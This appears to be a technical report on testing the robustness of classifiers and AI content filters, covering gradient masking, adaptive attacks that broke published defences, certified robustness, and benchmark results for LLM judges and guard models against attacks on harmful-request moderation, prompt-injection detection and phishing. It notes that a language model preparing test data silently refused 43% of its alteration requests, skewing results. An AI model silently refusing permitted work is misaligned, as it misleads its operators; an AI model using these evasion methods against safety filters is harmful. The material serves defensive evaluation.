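| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
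|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (clear marks), cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 (clear marks), raw scores | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 (borderline marks), cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 (borderline marks), raw scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 (borderline marks), cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
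| VGG-16 (borderline marks), raw scores | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value and could turn an empty bubble into a filled one. No classifier can be robust to that, so the 100% in the first row comes from a fault in the test. The third row is just as suspicious, because accuracy rises with the budget. VGG-16 would have looked normal in a test that stopped at 64/255.

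But masking doesn't prove that a classifier is weak. The first network had zero gradients for all 1,000 bubbles in a separate test, yet attacks using the better loss still found no failures at 4/255 or 8/255.

In an election, even a small error in the score could matter. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a margin of two percentage points and 12% of voters leaving the contest blank. If every ballot carries the pattern and it works on 10% of them, the losing candidate could win by about half a point. This assumes 30% of voters whose ballots wrongly show two votes submit them anyway. Printing and scanning weakened the real attacks considerably, although some still worked.

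### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

A defence can also score well because the attack doesn't account for it. Adaptive attacks do, but in 2017 researchers rarely used them to test their defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences with adaptive attacks and found that the combinations offered little more protection than their individual parts.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The researchers found three causes and a way around each:

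- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient.
- Others change the input or the network at random, so the gradient from one run can be misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Others pass the input through a long chain of computations, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid the chain, or approximate it.

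These methods completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their scores below those claimed in the original papers.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it was supposed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which was already a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool, probably because it had trained on examples from a weak attack and never learned to resist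 a strong one.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. They picked the 13 to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but it does show that a test described as adaptive can still be weak. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

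One of the 13 defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless beyond a very short distance. The developers had tested the defense with 20 to 40 attack steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for their adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

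"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences it tested. In late 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks also defeat most published defences for language models.

### Compression defences under several attacks

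Räber and colleagues applied these lessons to compression defences. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier at a budget of 4/255 with each of three compression models in front of it. Hyperprior is designed to stay close to the original image, while HiFiC and the CRDR setting shown here are designed to produce realistic reconstructions.

| Attack | Hyperprior | HiFiC | CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|
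| None | 78.73% | 61.53% | 61.72% |
| Attacker doesn't know about the compression | 48.76% | 59.52% | 59.80% |
| White-box, using the defence's real gradient | 78.84% | 11.83% | 35.88% |
| Adaptive, skipping the compression in the gradient | 10.94% | 44.65% | 56.36% |
| Adaptive, using the gradient of a trained imitation | 0.98% | 24.04% | 47.62% |

(The paper calls the attacker in the second row "black-box", although this attacker can use the classifier's gradients.)

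The white-box attack failed against the defence using Hyperprior compression, but an attacker with less information cut accuracy to 48.76%. Räber and colleagues then replaced the real gradient with random numbers and ran the attack for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% using the real gradient, so the gradient did not help the attacker. An attack through a network trained to imitate the compression broke the defence almost completely.

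Attacks using the real gradient worked best against HiFiC and CRDR, as expected without serious gradient masking. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction makes a classifier harder to fool. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 31% of its clean level with realistic CRDR and 17% with a less realistic setting of the same model, so the advantage isn't just due to higher clean accuracy.

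But some masking may remain. Around an attacked image, the loss varied about six times as much with either CRDR setting as with the classifier alone, and an uneven loss is hard for PGD to follow. Räber and colleagues themselves call for stronger attacks on realistic compression.

### A checklist for testers

The first four checks below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the fifth addresses attacks that stop too early.

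| Check | Reason | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget must not raise robust accuracy | It permits every change that a smaller budget permits | ResNet-20 rises from 16.8% to 64.7% on ballots |
| An unlimited budget should bring robust accuracy close to zero | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class | ResNet-20 stays at 100% on ballots |
| Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks | They can correct their direction after each step | A classifier keeps 60% accuracy under PGD but 50% under one step |
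| Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | Adversarial examples from another network beat the white-box attack on thermometer encoding |
| More steps and restarts should stop changing the result | Otherwise the attack is still finding failures | CRDR drops from 24.36% to 10.86% between 10 and 50 steps |

Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools the classifier on an input where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

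Small violations can occur without masking. Attacks with random starts give slightly different results each time, and the black-box Square Attack slightly outperformed PGD on the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues. A tester can handle a small gap by counting an input as fooled if any of the attacks fools it. If the gap is large, the tester should find the fault and repeat the whole test, because the fault probably affected the other results too.

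The checks need adjusting for a text filter. If altered spam must still contain its offer, even unlimited rewording may not get every message past the filter. For the second check, the tester should therefore let the attack replace the whole message, even if the meaning changes. If the attack still can't find a text that the filter accepts, the search is broken. For the last check, the tester can raise the number of queries instead of the number of steps.

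Rounding can also stall a text attack that uses no gradients. Suppose a filter reports its confidence to the nearest 10%. If replacing one word lowers the confidence that a message is spam from 97% to 95.5%, the filter reports 100% both times, so a greedy search might discard a useful replacement. Trying several replacements at once, or attacking a version of the filter that reports exact scores, would show whether rounding is stalling the attack.

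### What passing the checks doesn't prove

The checks compare attack runs to find contradictions, so they can miss a weakness that every run shares. If an attack fails on the same adversarial examples at every budget and with any number of steps, its results will look consistent.

One of the 13 defences adds random noise to an image many times and rejects the image if the network's scores shift too much. The noise should, in theory, disturb adversarial examples more than ordinary images. The defence's developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the evaluation, partly because it included little beyond detection rates.

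The attacks failed because of their objectives, so running them for more steps would not have exposed the weakness. PGD tends to produce images that the network labels with unusual confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images unusually close to the decision boundary, and the defence could recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its raw scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the random noise, every altered image fooled the classifier and the defence detected none of them.

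A high score is more credible if someone other than the developer has also tried and failed to break the defence, with full access to its code and enough time to try several ideas. Even then, only a proof could show that no permitted change would fool the classifier.

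## Scores backed by proof

Certified robustness is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's label. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have such a proof.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof method gives a lower bound, because an input counts as robust only if the method proves that no allowed change makes the classifier get it wrong.

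### The gap between attack and proof

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same image classifiers. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, the CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 68.39% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. Out of every 10,000 images, it therefore withstands every permitted change on at least 6,508 and fails on at least 3,161, including those it mislabels without any attack. The other 331 are undecided because AutoAttack did not fool the network on them, but its robustness on them was not proven.

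Melis and colleagues trained this network to be easy to verify, partly by having it imitate a "teacher" network that had trained only on adversarial examples. The table compares the two networks.

| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Verifiable | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
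| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Verifiable | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Verifiable | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The teachers do better under attack, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them, so a certified accuracy near zero does not show that a network is easy to fool. The zeros are also rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier had failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. With ten images, the 95% Wilson interval extends to 28%.

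### How a verifier works

For a linear classifier, the proof takes a single calculation, like the one showing that no change of up to 0.1 per feature could flip the three-feature classifier's label.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method for a neural network. It starts with the range of values each input feature can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each internal signal can take. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the network is robust on that input.

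The ranges from interval propagation are often too wide. Suppose a toy network with one input x computes two signals, a = 2x and b = x, and then the score a − b − 0.25. If x is 0.5 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, the true score is x − 0.25, which is always at least 0.15. Interval propagation gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for a and 0.4 to 0.6 for b, so its lower bound on the score is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05. The proof fails because the method combines the lowest a with the highest b, although no single x produces both. In deep networks, such errors build up from layer to layer.

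A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, it is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.15. Both are positive, which proves robustness over the whole range. This approach is called branch and bound. With enough splits it can settle any problem, but each split can double the number of cases, so 20 successive splits can produce about a million. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

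Most verifiers combine branch and bound with bounds tighter than plain intervals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals. Conservative methods, which may decline to answer, worked on larger networks, but not on ones that could classify ImageNet well.

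Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Melis and colleagues penalised their network when interval propagation gave a low worst-case score. Training with these loose intervals works better than training with tighter bounds, perhaps because tighter bounds make the training objective harder to optimise.

Another option is to limit how steeply the network's scores can change. CLEVER estimates the maximum slope from samples, but some networks are designed to guarantee a maximum, so the same calculation gives a proof. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such networks the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One of them, SortNet, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% there, compared with 35.84% for the network from Melis and colleagues.

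### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size and doesn't need access to their weights. It adds noise to the input and takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of an image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy. The most common label is the prediction of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. Use the vote to calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label.
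4. If p is above 50%, certify that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Otherwise, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 when p = 0.90 and about 1.16 when p = 0.99.

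The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, a move of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the votes, and the share can't fall to 50% until the move reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because some classifier with the same p fails just beyond R.

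Nobody can calculate the true probability for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a limited number of copies. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976. The radius is then about 0.99 instead of 1.16.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the probability is 100%. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on the probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies this is 0.9931, which gives a maximum radius of about 1.23 when σ = 0.5. The table shows how slowly this maximum rises as n increases, with σ kept at 0.5.

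| Unanimous votes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius the tester can certify | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2.0 would take about 220,000 unanimous votes. More noise raises the maximum, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. With the best σ for each radius, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. (A change of size 1.0 could alter one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 out of 255.) *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reported 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

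These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the original network on single images gets no guarantee. With the settings Cohen and colleagues used, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to 50%, so a filter needs a rule for messages it abstains on.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. The method computes the full certificate for a few hundred ordinary inputs and uses the results to set a confidence threshold. It then certifies a new input if a single noisy copy scores above the threshold. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, it certified 48.5% of images with the correct label, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. It ran the network 51 times per image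 instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 runs were for choosing the label.

Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs receive approval after an attacker has flipped their label. They assume that the attacker doesn't control which original inputs arrive. Spammers do control this, and a spammer who just wants to get any message through could keep sending the kinds of message that the method wrongly approves.

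### Certificates for text

For very small changes to text, a tester can try every version. Xu and colleagues did this when they calculated exact values of ρ. If no single-word replacement changes the classifier's label for a sentence, the exhaustive search is a proof. But a 40-word sentence has about 700 billion versions when two words can be replaced from a 30,000-word vocabulary.

Smoothing can cover more kinds of changes by using random edits instead of numerical noise. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words at random and replaces them with words of similar meaning. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier smoothing certificates for word substitutions don't cover inserted or deleted words. Its method deletes words at random and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on the remaining text, which gives certificates for edit distance, counted here in whole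 words.

Suppose a smoothed spam filter deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and 95% of the shortened copies of a message get the label "spam". A spammer then replaces r words. Whenever the random deletion removes all r of them, the shortened copy is the same as one from the original message. This happens with probability 0.9^r, so the share of "spam" votes can't fall below

0.95 − (1 − 0.9^r)

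For five replacements, the lower limit is 54%, and the message keeps its label whatever the new words are. For six it is 48%, so the proof fails. (This leaves out the uncertainty from taking a limited number of votes.)

Zargarbashi and colleagues give results for a smoothed classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The classifier uses an earlier deletion method with a fixed rate. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single token.

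| Edits the attacker may make | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |

The smoothed classifier keeps the correct label on 84.7% of articles whichever single token the attacker changes. That is impressive next to the single-word attack from Xu and colleagues, which succeeded 82.7% of the time against an ordinary news classifier. The two tests aren't equivalent, since one word can consist of several tokens.

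Huang and colleagues improved on the fixed rate by deleting a larger share of words from longer texts, which can usually lose more words and still be recognisable. On Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, this raised the average certified distance from 0.75 to 0.99 edits, counting misclassified reviews as zero. Clean accuracy was 57%, compared with 69% without smoothing.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the typical number of altered texts that a certificate covers. For a 200-word message and a 50,000-word vocabulary, thirty orders of magnitude correspond to roughly five more edits. Such a message allows 10 million single-word replacements, so each additional edit multiplies the count by a factor in the millions.

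The sample specification for a spam filter allowed changes to 10% of the words, or 20 words in a 200-word message. Certificates that cover a handful of edits fall well short of that. An operator could report certified accuracy for three edits alongside accuracy under an attack with the full budget, but these would be bounds for different threat models, so the true accuracy for either budget may not lie between them.

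### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate covers only the changes included in its definition. If a spammer rewrites the whole message, the new version may be 50 edits from the original, so a certificate for five edits doesn't cover it.

A certificate can also guarantee that a classifier makes a mistake. One edit, such as changing "now" to "not", can withdraw the offer in a spam message, but a certificate for one edit guarantees that the filter gives both versions the same label. If their true labels differ, the filter must mislabel one of them.

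A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% of images were both certified and correctly labelled. A fifth of the certificates were therefore for labels that were wrong even without an attack. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled inputs.

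An attacker can also seek out such certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates attacks on smoothed classifiers by the size of the region around the altered image that the method certifies as the wrong class. To conclude from a certificate of radius 0.5 that the original image had the same label, the operator must know that the attacker moved it by less than 0.5. The operator can't learn that distance from the certificate.

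### Whether a perfect guardrail is possible

Some researchers ask whether a filter could block every forbidden text, however an attacker words it. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that it can't. He considers guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system will process, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. The argument has four steps:

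1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces another, longer one.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
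4. That program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it is shorter than n bits but still outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

Therefore, no checker can confirm any of these statements for large n, although infinitely many are true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the proof alone. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "prize". It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the four steps apply, yet a simple text search blocks them all.

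The conclusion is more plausible for policies about meaning or consequences. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, if a language model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on one word meets this condition. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) covers policies that don't meet it because they forbid programs for what they do when they run. An algorithm can block all such programs only by also blocking some harmless ones.

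Vassilev's first proof assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. His second covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle, though he points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. The second proof is weaker because, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that fails to prove it is working correctly.

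Even if an evading prompt exists, the proof doesn't show how common such prompts are or how long an attacker would need to find one. A filter that misses one message in a trillion has evading prompts, just as one that misses one in ten does. The argument is also compatible with certificates, which cover a limited set of changes to a particular input and don't guarantee that the label is correct.

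Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for breaking a guardrail. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof was published in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and that he recommends operators keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have, and measuring the resources needed requires testing the actual filter.

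## Testing a content filter: designs and recent results

Researchers have published tests of filters for misinformation, phishing and harmful requests to chatbots. These tests follow the procedure described so far, but their scores depend heavily on the starting messages, the definition of success and the program that writes the attacks.

### BODEGA: testing misinformation classifiers

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) presents BODEGA, an open framework for testing classifiers that detect misinformation on four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each.

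| Task | Input | What the classifier should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | Articles from strongly biased outlets |
| Propaganda | One sentence | Sentences that use a propaganda technique |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | Claims that the evidence refutes |
| Rumours | A Twitter post with its replies | Threads that start from a rumour |

BODEGA assumes a gray-box attacker, who knows the type of model, has its training data and sees its scores, but can't see its parameters. It sets no limit on queries but records how many each attack uses.

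Most text tests fix a limit on the changes and count how many labels flip. BODEGA accepts a flip of any size and gives it a lower score the more the text has changed:

BODEGA score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The score for each attack is the product of its success (1 if the label flips, 0 if not), the similarity of meaning between the original and changed texts, and their similarity of characters. A language model called BLEURT estimates the similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1. The similarity of characters is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. If an attack flips the label of a 100-character message by replacing 10 characters, and BLEURT's estimate is 0.8, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The final score is the average over all the texts, including those where the attack failed.

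A high score is good for the attacker. It means that the classifier has low robustness, as He, Song and Massey (2024) point out in *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*. The average also combines the share of flipped labels with quality, so an attack that flips half the texts with a quality of 0.72 scores 0.36, the same as one that flips 90% of them with a quality of 0.4. Testers should therefore report the share of flipped labels separately.

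The character term also penalises good paraphrases. Suppose an attacker rewrites a false story so that the BLEURT score for meaning is 0.9 but the character similarity is only 0.3. The BODEGA score is 0.27, although readers would get the same false story. BODEGA therefore measures how well a classifier resists small edits, and it could make a filter look safer than it is against people who rewrite whole texts.

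The targeted version of the test is more useful for a filter. It starts only from misinformation that the classifier caught, and an attack succeeds if the classifier then labels the altered text as credible. The untargeted version also counts an attack as successful when it changes a wrong label to the right one.

### Similarity scores and human readers

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts from each task. In 66 of these 80 texts (82.5%), the meaning still fitted the original label. The rumour task did worst, with 8 of its 20 texts changed too much. These were the best-scoring results of a strong attack on a weak classifier, so the share of valid texts was probably lower among the rest.

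*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams attacked misinformation classifiers by making small changes to texts. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains human judgments of 680 of the altered texts. By majority vote, 318 (47%) kept the original meaning, 246 (36%) changed it and 116 (17%) made no sense. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

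### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers: BiLSTM (a small network with about a million parameters), BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The table gives the BODEGA score of the best targeted attack, so a lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
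|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The smallest network was the easiest to fool on every task. BERT was more robust than both Gemma models on three tasks, although it is much smaller. According to the paper's abstract, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The 27% figure is the relative gap on fact checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT.

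The results don't establish that larger language models are easier to fool. Gemma 7B was by far the most robust model on news articles and, in the untargeted test, the hardest to fool on propaganda. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some gaps are small. Only about 30% of the propaganda data is positive, so a targeted test on 416 sentences has roughly 120 starting texts, minus those the classifier missed. The models also differed in training as well as size, because the researchers trained the Gemma models with a method that saves memory by adjusting few parameters.

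The number of queries varied even more than the scores. The best targeted attacks took an average of 50 to 250 queries on the short texts in the propaganda and fact-checking tasks, and up to about 2,300 on news articles. A platform that blocks an account after 100 attempts would stop many of these attacks. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) adds a query limit to the BODEGA test for this reason.

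### Eight filters under the same attacks

BODEGA tests classifiers trained for one task. Many operators now use general-purpose language models as filters, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared these with two other designs. They tested eight systems:

- Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, writes no text. The operator defines questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer.
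- Five language models act as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM. Each receives the same questions as a prompt and writes down its probabilities.
- Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 are classifiers trained only for filtering.

Li and colleagues tested the systems on four tasks: moderating requests to a chatbot, detecting prompt injections, choosing between actions, and detecting phishing emails. Most tests used 100 cases per condition, and the attacks comprised 50 variants from 13 families. The researchers gave each system the same altered text and used the same rules to turn its answers into decisions. A chatbot request was blocked if the system put the probability that it was harmful at 0.70 or higher, and sent to human review if the probability was at least 0.35 but below 0.70.

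The researchers also sent each unaltered request and email twice more to see how often decisions changed without an attack. Jev changed 1% of its decisions on requests, while the language models changed between 4.8% and 8.6%. An attack success rate of 5% would therefore suggest that the attack had some effect on Jev, but for the language models it could be due entirely to inconsistency.

Li and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals by drawing 10,000 new samples from their results, allowing repeats, and taking the middle 95% of the rates. This method shares a problem with the textbook formula. If an attack never succeeds, as in several of the results for Jev, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, by contrast, extends to about 5% for no successes in 79 attempts.

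The second problem came from a language model that prepared some of the altered requests. In the first run, it silently refused to alter 43% of the requests it was given. Jev then appeared much more robust than the language models it was compared with. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Jev and 23% to 38% of the time against the others. The gap disappeared once every request had a proper altered version.

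### Requests to a chatbot

The table shows the results for harmful requests. The last column applies the formula for detection under attack from the section on calculating scores.

| System | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged before the attack | Success rate of the strongest attack | Harmful requests still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 27% | 79% | 9% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 79% | 56% | 35% |
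| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 81% | 54% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 88% | 25% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9% | 81% | 28% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 89% | 15% | 76% |

Li and colleagues describe Jev as the hardest of the eight systems to fool on this task, but the ranking covers only six because Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 can't answer the questions the task uses. Jev's lead over the two GPT models is too large to be due to chance, with an interval of 3% to 15% against 44% to 67% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Jev's interval overlaps GLM-5.1's, which is 8% to 23%.

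The ranking changes when the filters are compared by how many harmful requests they flag under attack. GLM-5.1 still flagged about 76 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 72 for Jev, and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The difference of four requests could be chance, but an operator choosing by attack success rate alone would have picked Jev and had many more false alarms.

Part of Jev's advantage may come from its strictness, since it flagged 27% of the harmless requests in this test. The researchers used thresholds that Jev's vendor recommends and didn't adjust them for the language models. If they had made the GPT models equally strict, the attack would probably have succeeded less often against them. The 27% rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in this test were designed to resemble harmful ones.

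It is unclear how many of the successful attacks exposed real failures of the filter. The strongest attack added context that made answering seem less harmful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the altered request may be less harmful. They recorded only whether the filter let the request through, and would have had to check what a chatbot wrote in response to settle the question.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Of the 79 harmful requests that Jev flagged at first, the attack got 7 past it and moved another 12 from "block" to "review". The success rate is 9% if only a pass counts and 24% if any weaker decision counts. Jev's reported confidence was low on all 7 that passed, so an operator who sends uncertain decisions to a person would have caught them.

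### Phishing emails

Jev did worse on phishing. Before any attack, it caught 62 of 100 phishing emails, about the same as the GPT models, while the GLM models caught 77 to 81. Attacks that add false information about the input's safety had never worked against Jev on chatbot requests, but on phishing the best of them made Jev miss 19% to 29% of the emails it had caught before.

The GPT models resisted these attacks no better than Jev did. The strongest attack succeeded 29% of the time against Jev, 33% against GPT-6 Astra and 28% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% against the GLM models. After this attack, Jev and the GPT models each still caught about 44 of the 100 emails, while the GLM models caught roughly 70 to 75.

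Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does best when it can check a clear rule. A harmful request often names the harm, whereas a phishing email is suspicious because of the combination of its sender, links, urgency and tone. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one collection of phishing emails, all in English.

Llama Guard 3 had the worst result. It caught 52 emails before any attack, but a different kind of attack got 62% of those through, so it still caught only about 20. The same attack had no effect on Jev. A similar one made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag inputs as prompt injections, so training a classifier specifically for filtering doesn't make an attack's effect on it predictable.

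Prompt Guard 2 is another example of how a shared threshold can be unfair. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have missed every prompt injection in the test. After Li and colleagues lowered the threshold, its larger version caught 64% of them and flagged 5% of clean cases by mistake.

### When the attacker can try again

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search against Jev and GPT-6 Astra. For each system, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and allowed up to eight queries per request, keeping each change that helped. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev (95% Wilson interval about 4% to 21%) and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra (about 13% to 35%). If the two systems were equally easy to fool, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

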